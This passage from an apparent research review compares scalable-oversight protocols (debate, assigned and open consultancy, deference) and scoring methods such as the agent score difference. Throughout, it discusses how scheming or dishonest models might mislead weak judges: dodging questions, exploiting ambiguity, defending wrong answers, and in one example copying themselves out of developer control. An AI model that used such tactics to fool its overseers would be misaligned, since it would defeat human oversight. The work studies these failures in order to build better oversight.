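On a logic or mathematics problem, however, the question determines the answer. A perfect reasoner with the full question could work out Y from X₀, so the messages would add nothing. Real judges can still benefit from the messages because they miss things that follow from what they have read, but the same weakness leaves them open to bad arguments. The 2025 analysis notes that each debater gains by convincing the judge whether or not its answer is correct, and that this can push accuracy below that of a model working alone. On these problems, debate has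 to help the judge reason more than it misleads the judge, whereas on problems with hidden information it can also help just by supplying a missing fact.

This fits the pattern in the 2024 results. Elasky and colleagues also attribute debate's wins over consultancy on hidden passages in the QuALITY experiments to the evidence it gives the judge. Kenton and colleagues themselves doubt whether QuALITY tests the central idea of debate. More rounds didn't help on QuALITY, which suggests judges could answer from the opening statements, before either side had pointed out a flaw in the other's case.

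Debate's wins over consultancy on the text tasks need a different explanation, since no evidence was hidden from the judge. The assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and in a debate an opponent challenges that argument. This can limit the damage done by a misleading adviser without making the judge better than it would be with no adviser.

The judges' mistakes also support this account. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates on text tasks in which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's reasoning. Human judges of the QuALITY debates usually failed because the honest debater had picked its evidence badly. So the judge often lacked a good argument on the hidden stories, but had one on the logic problems and couldn't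 use it. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, a critic similarly learned to point out mistakes far more easily than to convince the judge of the true solution.

The 12 errors from TruthfulQA were more varied. Six involved ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer. In two, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. Two came from poor debating by the honest side and one from a logical error by the judge. In the last, the judge needed outside facts that it could not check. The six errors involving ambiguous questions may reflect badly written questions more than any weakness of debate.

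Evidence retrieval is therefore the best-supported explanation, but the 2024 experiment doesn't isolate it. The tasks with hidden articles differ from the others in subject and difficulty as well as in what the judge can see. GPQA appears in both groups, which allows a closer comparison, but the explanation hidden from the judge gives the debaters the reason the correct answer is correct, so they also know more than in the version without it. A cleaner test would keep the questions and debate transcripts the same and vary only whether the judge had the article.

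### Could these tests have missed a real advantage?

Some of the tasks may have been too easy to show a gain. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer to 84% of the questions by itself. If a judge can already answer most of the questions correctly, debate can help only on the rest, and it can also lead the judge to abandon correct answers. An average over all questions can hide a gain on the hard ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that experimenters must account for what judges believed before the debate, because accuracy afterwards may just reflect what they already knew.

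But easy questions can't explain every result. They would make the differences small, whereas debate made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than they were alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro also had more room to improve on MMMU, where it was right only 71% of the time, but it still showed no significant gain.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides better test material in five datasets, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. They contain long solutions that experts have confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. Models differed in how well they found the flaws, so an experimenter can use a model that does badly on a dataset as the judge and a better one as the debater. On some tasks, experts also did better than the best models of the time. These datasets would make it easier to create a real capability gap between judge and debater, but they don't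 show that debate would overcome it.

The questions may also have been too small. *When does debate help a weak judge?* points out that on small tasks, work that persuades a non-expert is often also good, but that this becomes less true as the work gets larger and harder to inspect. A judge can read a grade-school mathematics problem and two short solutions in full, but may not be able to do the same with a long research plan or a series of changes to a large program. In such cases the judge has access to everything but in practice sees only part of it, much like a judge from whom the article is hidden. Debate might regain its advantage there by directing the judge's attention to the part that matters. The 2024 experiment doesn't test this, since none of its text tasks were that large.

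Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training also worked against debate. Developers train chat models mostly to answer questions and select training methods using benchmarks of direct questions, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. Consistent with this, judges were more likely in debates than under other protocols to favour an answer because it came first or second. But showing the judge six worked examples brought no significant improvement, and asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either made no significant difference or made it less accurate. The researchers guess that a weak judge that works through the problem itself pays less attention to the better reasoning in the debate.

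Neither change amounts to training, so the hypothesis is still open. The same judges had no more practice with debates when the articles were hidden, and three of the four still benefited from debate, but the new information could have outweighed any trouble with the format. An experimenter could test the hypothesis by training a judge on debates and checking whether it then beats a judge that is questioned directly. Both judges would need the same amount of training on the same questions, because otherwise the extra practice alone could account for the gain.

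Another caveat is that developers had trained the debaters to be honest, among other things, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. That would have made debate look better than it is, because a judge can more easily reject a wrong answer when it is argued badly, and in direct questioning no one argues for a wrong answer. So the debaters' honesty can't explain why debate failed to beat direct questioning. Debate might do worse with models that lack this training. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

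### Free-form debate and debates with no right answer

The debates in these experiments were free-form, so the debaters could write whatever they liked within a word limit. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe earlier trials with people, which found problems with this format on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. They had considered questions about a hidden text but chose physics puzzles, partly because these use concepts that the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when floating ice melts.

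The dishonest debater could often avoid answering its opponent's questions precisely, and it often steered the debate away from the weak parts of its case. In response, the researchers considered more structured formats. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) have since returned to the free-form version in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

Another problem appears when neither debater is right. Kenton and colleagues always gave one debater the correct answer, so the judge only had to choose between the two. Elasky and Nakasako, who wrote *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* with a third researcher, also ran debates in which both sides could be wrong. They tested two models on two datasets of coding and reasoning tasks, with several ways of producing the answers and arguments. Debate lost to consultancy in most of the 16 conditions,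 the reverse of the 2024 result.

Consultancy changed only 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave without reading any arguments. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the judge less accurate. The researchers' explanation is that a judge who reads two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right, while a judge in consultancy reads no rebuttals and keeps more of its original doubt.

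This is a serious weakness for oversight, because two strong models may well both be wrong on a hard enough problem. The usual two-option experiments can't detect it, since one option is always correct. Proposer-critic debate is less exposed to it, because the judge assesses whether a single answer is correct and can reject it without accepting another.

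## What should a protocol be compared against?

The same protocol can look useful or useless depending on the baseline. The experiments described so far mostly compare debate with assigned consultancy, which it usually beats, and with direct questioning, which it beats mainly when the source is hidden from the judge. Three other possible baselines are a judge with full information, open consultancy, and deference, which means accepting the strong model's answer without checking it.

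| Baseline | What the judge has | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | The question alone | The strong model helps the judge more than it misleads |
| Judge with full information | The question and the hidden source | The protocol is better than reading the source |
| Assigned consultancy | One argument, for the wrong answer half the time | The protocol limits the harm a misleading adviser can do |
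| Open consultancy | One argument, for the answer the model prefers | The protocol adds something to hearing the model explain itself |
| Deference | The model's answer, accepted unchecked | Checking improves on the model's own accuracy |

A protocol should at least beat direct questioning, where the judge answers alone, but that may not be enough. Suppose the judge alone is right on 55% of questions and the strong model on 75%. A protocol that brings the judge to 65% has helped, but the judge would have done better by copying the model's answer.

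The judge with full information is more of an upper bound, and this comparison is possible only when the experimenter has hidden information from the protocol's judge. Kenton and colleagues wrote that matching it would have been strong evidence for debate, but debate fell short of it in their 2024 experiment.

### How 75% can be a win and a loss

An assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. An open consultant argues for the wrong answer only when it makes a mistake. On Kenton and colleagues' text tasks with nothing hidden, the strong model chose correctly 84% of the time, so the same judge would score 84%. A protocol with a judge accuracy of 75% is therefore 25 points above the first score and 9 points below the second, though both scores come from a judge who does no checking.

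A little algebra shows how hard deference is to beat. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the model chooses correctly, *a* the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so

judge accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Deference scores *p*. The judge does better only if the mistakes it corrects outnumber the right answers it throws away, which means

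*b* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

When the model is right 84% of the time, the right-hand side is 5.25, so a judge who wrongly rejects 10% of the right answers must catch more than 52.5% of the wrong ones to beat deference. At 88%, the model's accuracy on the tasks with a hidden article, the same judge must catch more than 73%. Once the model is right more than about 91% of the time, no judge with that rate of false alarms can beat deference, even one that catches every mistake.

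Deference provides no oversight even when it scores well, but it becomes a harder baseline to beat as models improve. Under assigned consultancy, a judge who believes everything scores 50% however good the model is.

### Roger's case for open consultancy

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should replace assigned consultancy with the open version as their usual baseline. He was thinking of AI systems that know more than their overseers and may be scheming, meaning that they appear to cooperate while working against them. Letting such a system choose which answer to defend looks careless. Roger's argument that it can work has four premises:

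1. On any given question, the best case the consultant can make for the correct answer convinces the judge to some degree, c_c, and its best case for the incorrect answer convinces the judge to some degree, c_i.
2. The consultant can tell which of the two is larger.
3. Training rewards the consultant with the probability that the judge gives to its chosen answer, so it learns to choose whichever answer it can defend more convincingly.
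4. The correct answer is easier to defend, so c_c > c_i.

If all four hold, the trained consultant chooses the correct answer even when it would prefer to deceive. The overseer can then use that choice without asking the judge again.

In the ferry example, suppose the best case for "no", which quotes the footnote, leaves the judge 95% sure, and the best case for "yes", which quotes the two totals, leaves the judge 80% sure. In open consultancy, the trained consultant argues for "no" because that case is more convincing. An assigned consultant has to argue for "yes" half the time, and a judge who is 80% sure will usually accept that answer. To avoid this mistake, the judge would have to know that a correct answer normally leaves it more than 80% sure. Open consultancy doesn't need such a well-calibrated judge, because the consultant compares the two cases itself.

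Assigned consultancy has an advantage only when premise 4 fails. If the two cases are equally convincing, a scheming consultant can choose the wrong answer every time, whereas a judge who trusts a randomly assigned consultant is right half the time. Roger replied that anyone who knew a question's two cases were equally convincing should decide at random instead of consulting an AI.

He also argued that open consultancy can beat debate, and gave three simplified models in which it does. In the first, judges are erratic. The convincingness of the correct case follows a normal distribution with mean ε and standard deviation σ, and that of the incorrect case has mean −ε and the same σ, with ε much smaller than σ. A debate judge picks whichever case seems more convincing, which is the correct one with probability Φ(√2 ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, that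 is about 56%. A consultant that can't predict the judge's noise does best by choosing the answer whose case is more convincing on average, which is always the correct one.

In the second model, the judge reads only Spanish and must decide a question about a long text that contains very little Spanish. Both debaters mostly quote lines the judge can't read, so the judge's accuracy is close to 50%. A consultant that doesn't know about the language barrier still does best by defending the truth, in case the judge understands. In the third model, the answer depends on a long calculation whose result is hard to predict. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to do the calculation honestly, since half the time the result will count against its own side. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose which answer to defend.

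Roger put a 70% probability on open consultancy beating both assigned consultancy and debate on the QuALITY stories, and 50% on the GPQA science questions, if the experimenters trained the consultant by reinforcement learning. He acknowledged that open consultancy, like debate, fails if the AI can argue equally well for truth and falsehood, if it avoids trying out good arguments during training so that training can't reinforce them, or if a few bad answers can cause a catastrophe.

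### Is truth more convincing without an opponent?

Khan, whose team ran the 2024 QuALITY debates between language models, objected mainly to the fourth premise, arguing that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. He said he could write plausible arguments both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one might accept it, but a judge who saw both would have to choose, and comparing them could expose the bad one. In a debate, the judge's probabilities for the two sides add up to 1, whereas in consultancy a judge can be highly convinced by each of two incompatible arguments on separate occasions.

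The correct answer might therefore be easier to defend in a debate but no easier in consultancy. Khan argued that when the false answer is more convincing, assigned consultancy is clearly safer than open consultancy, because a scheming consultant with a free choice would take every opportunity to mislead. He thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. In scalable oversight, the main difficulty is the gap in expertise, which he expected to make one-sided arguments hard to judge.

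Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, in large part because interactions between arguments often matter. He thought that when this starts to happen, and on which tasks, is an empirical question. He also acknowledged that his post might have overstated how far open consultancy dominates assigned consultancy.

Khan's objection undermines the erratic-judge model, which assumes that putting two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Roger had already called that assumption somewhat unrealistic. The objection does less damage to Roger's advice about baselines, because open consultancy can be a useful comparison even if it isn't safe. It is cheaper to run than debate because it needs only one model, so if debate can't beat it on some task, the second debater isn't worth paying for there.

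A researcher who had used assigned roles in earlier experiments defended them in the same discussion. A judge can score 90% by deferring to a model that is right 90% of the time, which leaves little room for one protocol to visibly outperform another. With assigned roles, the judge starts from even odds, so any information it gains from the procedure is easier to detect. The researcher had never meant assigned consultancy as a practical way to answer questions, and thought open consultancy should be compared with "open" debate, since a model trained on debate would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy makes sense as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to get debate to work.

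Kenton and colleagues also meant assigned consultancy to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the raters can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but they still called it a weak baseline. Both baselines seem worth reporting, because assigned consultancy shows how much the judge learns from an opponent and open consultancy is closer to what a developer would otherwise do.

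### What happened when the model chose its side

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate in 2024. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer that the model would give if questioned directly, and the antagonist has to defend the other. The researchers reused existing arguments instead of generating new ones. For open consultancy, they kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. For open debate, they relabelled the debaters in the existing debates according to that choice.

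On every group of tasks, judges accepted the model's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. As a result, they accepted slightly more of its right choices but rejected far fewer of its wrong ones. The researchers concluded that a consultant convinced the judge about equally well whether its choice was right or wrong.

Open consultancy had higher overall accuracy than open debate on the tasks with a hidden article. On the remaining tasks, the two were about equal with the strongest judge, and open consultancy was more accurate with the weaker ones. This follows from the algebra above, since right choices were much more common than wrong ones and so counted for more in the average.

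The first version of the study had a different result, which Roger helped to correct. He noticed that weak judges in open consultancy scored lower than they would have by trusting the consultant, and suggested that they were too suspicious of it. His comment led the DeepMind team to check its code, where it found an error. The code was supposed to pick out the consultancies that matched the consultant's own choice, but it had used the weak judge's answer to the question instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy scored roughly as high as the strong model did when answering directly, and higher than they did in open debate.

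The two sides still differed on what to measure. Roger saw open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and didn't expect it to catch the model's errors. In his version, the consultant has been trained to be convincing, and its choice is the final answer. The DeepMind team hadn't trained anything, and was interested in the judge's verdict because that is the feedback a model would receive in training.

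### Why training depends on catching wrong choices

In training, a judge who accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for it. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, training does not favor the right ones, even if the judge's accuracy looks high. The table shows this with invented acceptance rates for a model that chooses correctly 84% of the time.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Gap in acceptance |
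|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 100% | 100% | 84.0% | 0 points |
| Open consultancy | 95% | 90% | 81.4% | 5 points |
| Open debate | 85% | 50% | 79.4% | 35 points |

Here debate has the lowest accuracy but the most useful training signal. It withholds the reward from some right answers, but a right answer still earns much more on average than a wrong one. The agent score difference measures something similar to this gap. Under deference, the model would get full reward for its mistakes and keep making them. For someone who wants a single answer today, deference is the best of the three and debate the worst, as long as the model isn't trying to deceive.

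Kenton and colleagues thought that noticing the stronger model's mistakes was perhaps a judge's most important job in training. Their results favor debate on this measure, but they trained no models, so the advantage might not last in training. The questions on which the model chose wrong answers also differ from those on which it chose right ones, and are probably harder. The researchers used this to explain why judges were worse at rejecting a wrong answer from an open consultant than from an assigned one.

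Roger proposed an experiment that would settle more of the argument. It would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and test whether it ends up defending answers it thinks are wrong because they are easier to argue for. A version that is easier to run would generate eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge finds most convincing. He thought this version somewhat unrealistic because it gives the consultant a perfect model of its judge.

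### Do people do better than deference?

An early experiment suggested that people can do better with a model's help than by simply accepting its answers. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked with an unreliable language model answered more questions correctly than the model or the people did alone, both on exam questions from MMLU and on questions about QuALITY stories. The model gave its own preferred answer, much as in open consultancy, so participants could have deferred to it.

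Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for the gain on the exam questions. Participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong answer. In a replication by the original team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who sent more than one message were significantly less likely to be right. One might expect the opposite if careful cross-examination had produced the gain.

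The pattern fits a strategy in which a person answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest. Suppose the person knows the answer to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The pair would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%, nine points more than the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. The gain disappears once the model also knows everything the person knows, so the strategy would not help a person oversee a much stronger system.

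The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants did this. Hard questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same correlation even if the questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues also found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on the QuALITY stories, so the gain there needs another explanation.

They then ran a study with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, subjects in which people were unlikely to have an advantage. Each of 192 online participants answered four two-option questions with the help of GPT-3.5. The model's own answers, collected beforehand, were right on exactly three of the four. Participants gave a first guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half first read two arguments by the model, one for each option, which made their condition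 resemble a one-round debate.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Participants afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Deference | 75% |

The model helped people a lot, so comparing the procedure only with direct questioning would have made it look successful. But participants overall scored 71%, significantly worse than deference. Those who had read both arguments did not differ significantly from deference.

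Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore only about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Because the model was right three times out of four, that ratio would have had to be more than three for them to be more accurate than the model alone.

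Even the 72 successes overstate how well people evaluated the model. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The rest included people who learned nothing useful and a few who seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that deceives competently or one whose false beliefs are consistent.

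Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions where the model was wrong. This resembles the advantage of open debate with AI judges, but here the researchers found no matching loss when the model was right. This gain came from an exploratory analysis, though. Participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, because they were less inclined to trust a model that was usually right.

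### More time and a search engine

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues tried to give people a better chance. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers saw a written answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The answers were in fact right 75% of the time, as before. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. For a question about how to say in Lojban that someone could do nothing but cry, the list suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options.

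The list made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Neither group exceeded the model's 75%. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the list did significantly worse. The advice may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to guide a non-expert well.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without help from AI and scored 73%. Two of them got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study. The group was too small, and its scores too spread out, to estimate the average effect of seeing the AI's answer precisely, but the results do show that a person with a search engine could find most of the answers.

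Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, whether or not that support was relevant to the conclusion.

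That is plausible, but there is another possible explanation. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may be ones where an ordinary search also turns up misleading evidence. If so, people would have moved towards the wrong answer even without seeing it from an AI. Testing a larger group without the AI's answer could distinguish between these explanations, by measuring how far people move towards the wrong option on those questions anyway.

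When they wrote, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. *When does debate help a weak judge?* has since reported that debate beat its baselines when the judge was above a certain level of ability, but its judges were AI models.

Confirmation bias could also affect protocols that don't show the judge the model's preferred answer. A judge in a debate about whether an AI system is safe may know or guess the system's answer and start out inclined to agree with it. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. They recommend testing for it by giving judges the model's preferred answer before the protocol begins and measuring how much of the bias the protocol removes.

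## Can protocols of different kinds share one score and one code library?

Protocols of different kinds can in principle share one score and one code library if the score measures what a model gains by arguing for the truth, rather than how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed such a score, the agent score difference, in 2025, and their code library computes it for any protocol that ends with a judge giving a probability. So far, other teams have kept judge accuracy or chosen different replacements.

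Judge accuracy is less suitable because, under open consultancy, it depends on how honest current models are. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and it always did so when the researchers told it which answer was correct. A deceptive future model might argue for incorrect answers more often, which would lower judge accuracy even if the judge and the procedure stayed the same.

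### Two runs, two probabilities

The agent is the strong model whose honesty the experimenter wants to reward. To compute the agent score difference (ASD), the experimenter runs the same protocol twice on the same question. In one run, the agent argues for the true answer, and *p*ₜ is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other, the agent argues for the false answer, and *p*𝒻 is the probability the judge then gives to the false one. The score is

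ASD = ln *p*ₜ − ln *p*𝒻

A positive score means that the agent wins more of the judge's confidence with the truth.

Suppose the consultant in the ferry example argues for "no", the correct answer, and leaves the judge 80% sure of it. In a separate run, the consultant argues for "yes" and leaves the judge 60% sure of that. The ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to 1.4 because they come from separate conversations, and the judge heard only one side in each.

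If the judge had to choose, it would answer "no" in the first conversation and "yes" in the second. It agrees with whichever consultant is speaking, so under assigned consultancy it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Judge accuracy therefore does not show that the truthful consultant was more convincing.

The same judge can also get a much higher accuracy if the consultant chooses its side. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model that choice by supposing that the agent argues for the true answer with probability

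*q* = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

where β measures how little the agent responds to reward. With a very large β, the agent picks sides at random and the judge scores 50%. With β = 1, the agent in the ferry example tells the truth 57% of the time, so the judge scores 57%. As β approaches zero, the agent always picks the better-rewarded side, which here is the truth, and the judge scores 100%. That last case matches Roger's trained open consultant, which defends whichever answer it can make more convincing. The ASD is 0.29 in all of these cases.

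If a judge always believes the agent, it gives each answer a probability of 1 in that answer's run, so the ASD is zero, which is the right score for a protocol with no oversight. In direct questioning, the agent has no influence on the judge. If the judge gives the true answer a probability *p*, it gives the false one 1 − *p*, and the ASD is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The agent earns more by agreeing with what the judge already believes.

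The same is true of simultaneous debate if both debaters are copies of one model. Whichever copy counts as the agent, the judge reads the same transcript, with one speech for each answer. The two runs are therefore the same run, and the judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to 1. A judge who is 80% sure of the true answer gives an ASD of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. So if we compare simultaneous debate with direct questioning, the ASD is only the judge's probability in different units. It adds information when the judge hears only one side, or when debaters take turns and the order of speeches differs between the runs.

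The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer zero probability, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report results with the Brier score instead, which uses squared errors. Their Brier formula simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*𝒻), which ranges from −2 to 2 and equals 0.4 in the ferry example.

The two versions can rank protocols differently, because the logarithmic one depends only on the ratio of the probabilities. In one protocol, a very suspicious judge might give the true answer 15% when the agent defends it and the false answer 5%. The protocol's logarithmic ASD would be about 1.10, far above the ferry consultancy's 0.29, but its Brier version would be only 0.2, half the ferry figure. The Brier version seems more relevant to training if the reward is the judge's probability itself. Kenton and colleagues used something close to this in their 2026 training runs. They sampled the judge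 eight times and rewarded the model with the share of votes it won.

### What a new protocol needs in SOlib

The library, a Python package called SOlib, has two main building blocks, agents and protocols. An agent receives the conversation so far and an answer to defend, and returns text. A protocol receives an agent, a question and an answer to defend, runs the whole exchange, and returns the judge's probability for that answer. The experiment runs the protocol once for each answer and compares the scores.

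To add a protocol, a researcher writes a new version of the protocol class that specifies who sees what, and in what order, before the judge rules. The package provides the method for running the experiment, but the researcher also has to choose the agent and judge models and supply questions that each have one correct and one incorrect answer.

Direct questioning has a single step, which passes the question to the judge. "Propaganda", the researchers' name for a protocol with one argument and no questions, asks the agent for an argument, then shows it to the judge. They use it as a simple model of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the judge's probability as the rating. Consultancy adds a loop in which the judge's side writes a follow-up question and the consultant replies, until they reach the turn limit, and debate adds an opponent.

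Critique would fit this design too, since it can end with a probability that a proposed answer is correct, but a researcher would have to decide whether to score the proposer's honesty or the critic's. Decomposition would be harder to fit, because an agent defending "yes" in the ferry example might get the subquestion of whether the counting method changed, and the experimenter would need a rule to decide when the agent lies about it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested neither protocol. They suggest replacing the labels "correct" and "incorrect" with ratings of quality, which would extend the method to tasks without a single right answer.

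### A demonstration on 100 problems

Their demonstration used 100 GSM8K problems with GPT-4o mini as the only judge. The five agent configurations were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek V3 without one. The judge never had a calculator. Debate and consultancy each ran in four versions, with two or four turns and different speaking orders.

The table also gives the expected judge score, which is the average of the judge's scores on the two runs, weighted by how often the agent would choose each side with β = 1. Scores closer to zero are better.

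| Protocol | ASD, Brier version | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Direct questioning | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

Debate came first on both measures, and consultancy scored far below direct questioning. A single argument tied with direct questioning on ASD but had a worse expected judge score.

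Debate's lead over direct questioning is smaller than it looks in ASD units. For direct questioning and simultaneous debate, the ASD can be converted back to the judge's average probability for the correct answer, which was about 81% for the judge alone and 85% after debate. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the 81% figure could be as large as eight points either way if the judge was nearly certain each time. The comparison is more precise than that because every protocol used the same questions, but the result still needs a larger test.

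An earlier experiment from the same code repository is another reason for caution. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, the GSM8K study with seven debaters and four judges, found no consistent advantage for debate over direct questioning. It measured judge accuracy rather than ASD, but this can't explain the different outcome, because ASD for these two protocols depends only on the judge's probabilities. Chance or the change of models could explain it.

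Consultancy scored much too low for chance to explain the result. By the researchers' formula, the judge's average probability for the answer it heard defended was only 14 to 18 percentage points higher when that answer was true than when it was false. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate, because the single-argument protocol, which has no questions, did much better.

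However, the two protocols also used different prompts. The researchers told consultants that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. For the single-argument protocol, they reused the debaters' prompt, which mentions an opponent arguing for the other answer, although there was none. An agent that expects a rebuttal may argue more carefully. In preliminary tests with another model, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions did not significantly change accuracy. Running consultancy with and without questions, using the same prompt, would show how much of the gap the questions cause.

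The calculator was a new way to give the strong model an advantage, alongside hidden information and greater ability. It probably made little difference here. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the incorrect solutions, to avoid simple arithmetic mistakes because the agents would have calculators. They asked instead for conceptual errors that a calculator doesn't expose, such as subtracting two numbers in the wrong order.

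### Does the score work if models lie badly?

To compute the ASD, an experimenter has to tell a model to argue for a false answer and then treat its performance as an example of how a deceptive model would argue. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that all their results depend on current models imitating dishonesty reasonably well.

If a model lies badly, *p*𝒻 is low and the ASD is high, even when the protocol did nothing to expose the lie. GPT-4 lied badly as a consultant in the 2023 experiment. Jiang and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that models trained on human feedback often refuse to argue for incorrect positions.

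If models lied equally badly under every protocol, the scores would be too high, though the ranking of protocols might still be correct. But a model may lie more willingly as a debater, with an assigned role in a contest, than as an adviser to someone who trusts it. Researchers could check this by giving human readers the dishonest arguments from each protocol, with no opponent or questions, and comparing how persuasive the arguments are.

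A protocol with a good average score may reward honesty on almost every question but still reward a lie on the few where a lie does the most damage. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a single piece of vulnerable code that lets an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control. They propose that future studies also look at a protocol's worst scores. They also hope to predict how a protocol will work with more capable models by relating the ASD to the agent's skill, but they note that such a trend is not guaranteed to hold.

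### When the judge rules on a single answer

The 2026 experiments by Elasky et al. and Kenton et al. did not require the strong model to lie on request. The model tried to solve each problem, and the judge decided whether its answer was correct, so the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes.

Accuracy can mislead because correct and incorrect answers are rarely equally common. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is 90% accurate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing AI judges, makes the same objection, because safety evaluations often contain far more cases of one kind than the other.

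Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 instead. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, TN the incorrect answers it rejects, and FP the incorrect answers it accepts. The judge gets one F1 score for each kind of answer, and macro-F1 is their average:

F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for incorrect answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

With 90 correct answers and 10 incorrect ones, a judge that approves everything gets an F1 of 180/190, or about 0.95, on the correct answers and zero on the incorrect ones. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, is about 0.47.

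Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the same four counts. *HoarePrompt* (2025), a study of how well language models judge whether programs are correct, uses it for similar reasons and gives the formula:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge gets 1, a judge who guesses at random gets about 0, and a judge who is always wrong gets −1. If the judge approves everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers conventionally count as 0.

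The table compares that judge with one who accepts 80 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 8 of the 10 incorrect ones. It also includes balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected.

| | Approves everything | Checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.54 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 84% |

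Plain accuracy is the only one of these measures that favors a judge who checks nothing. This matters when comparing protocols because a protocol can make the judge more agreeable. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 partly because consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the proposer, whether it was right or wrong. On the three model pairs where debate helped, the F1 score rose over consultancy by 21 to 25 points for incorrect answers and by 4 to 7 points for correct ones. Plain accuracy would have combined these two changes in proportions that depend on how often the proposer was right.

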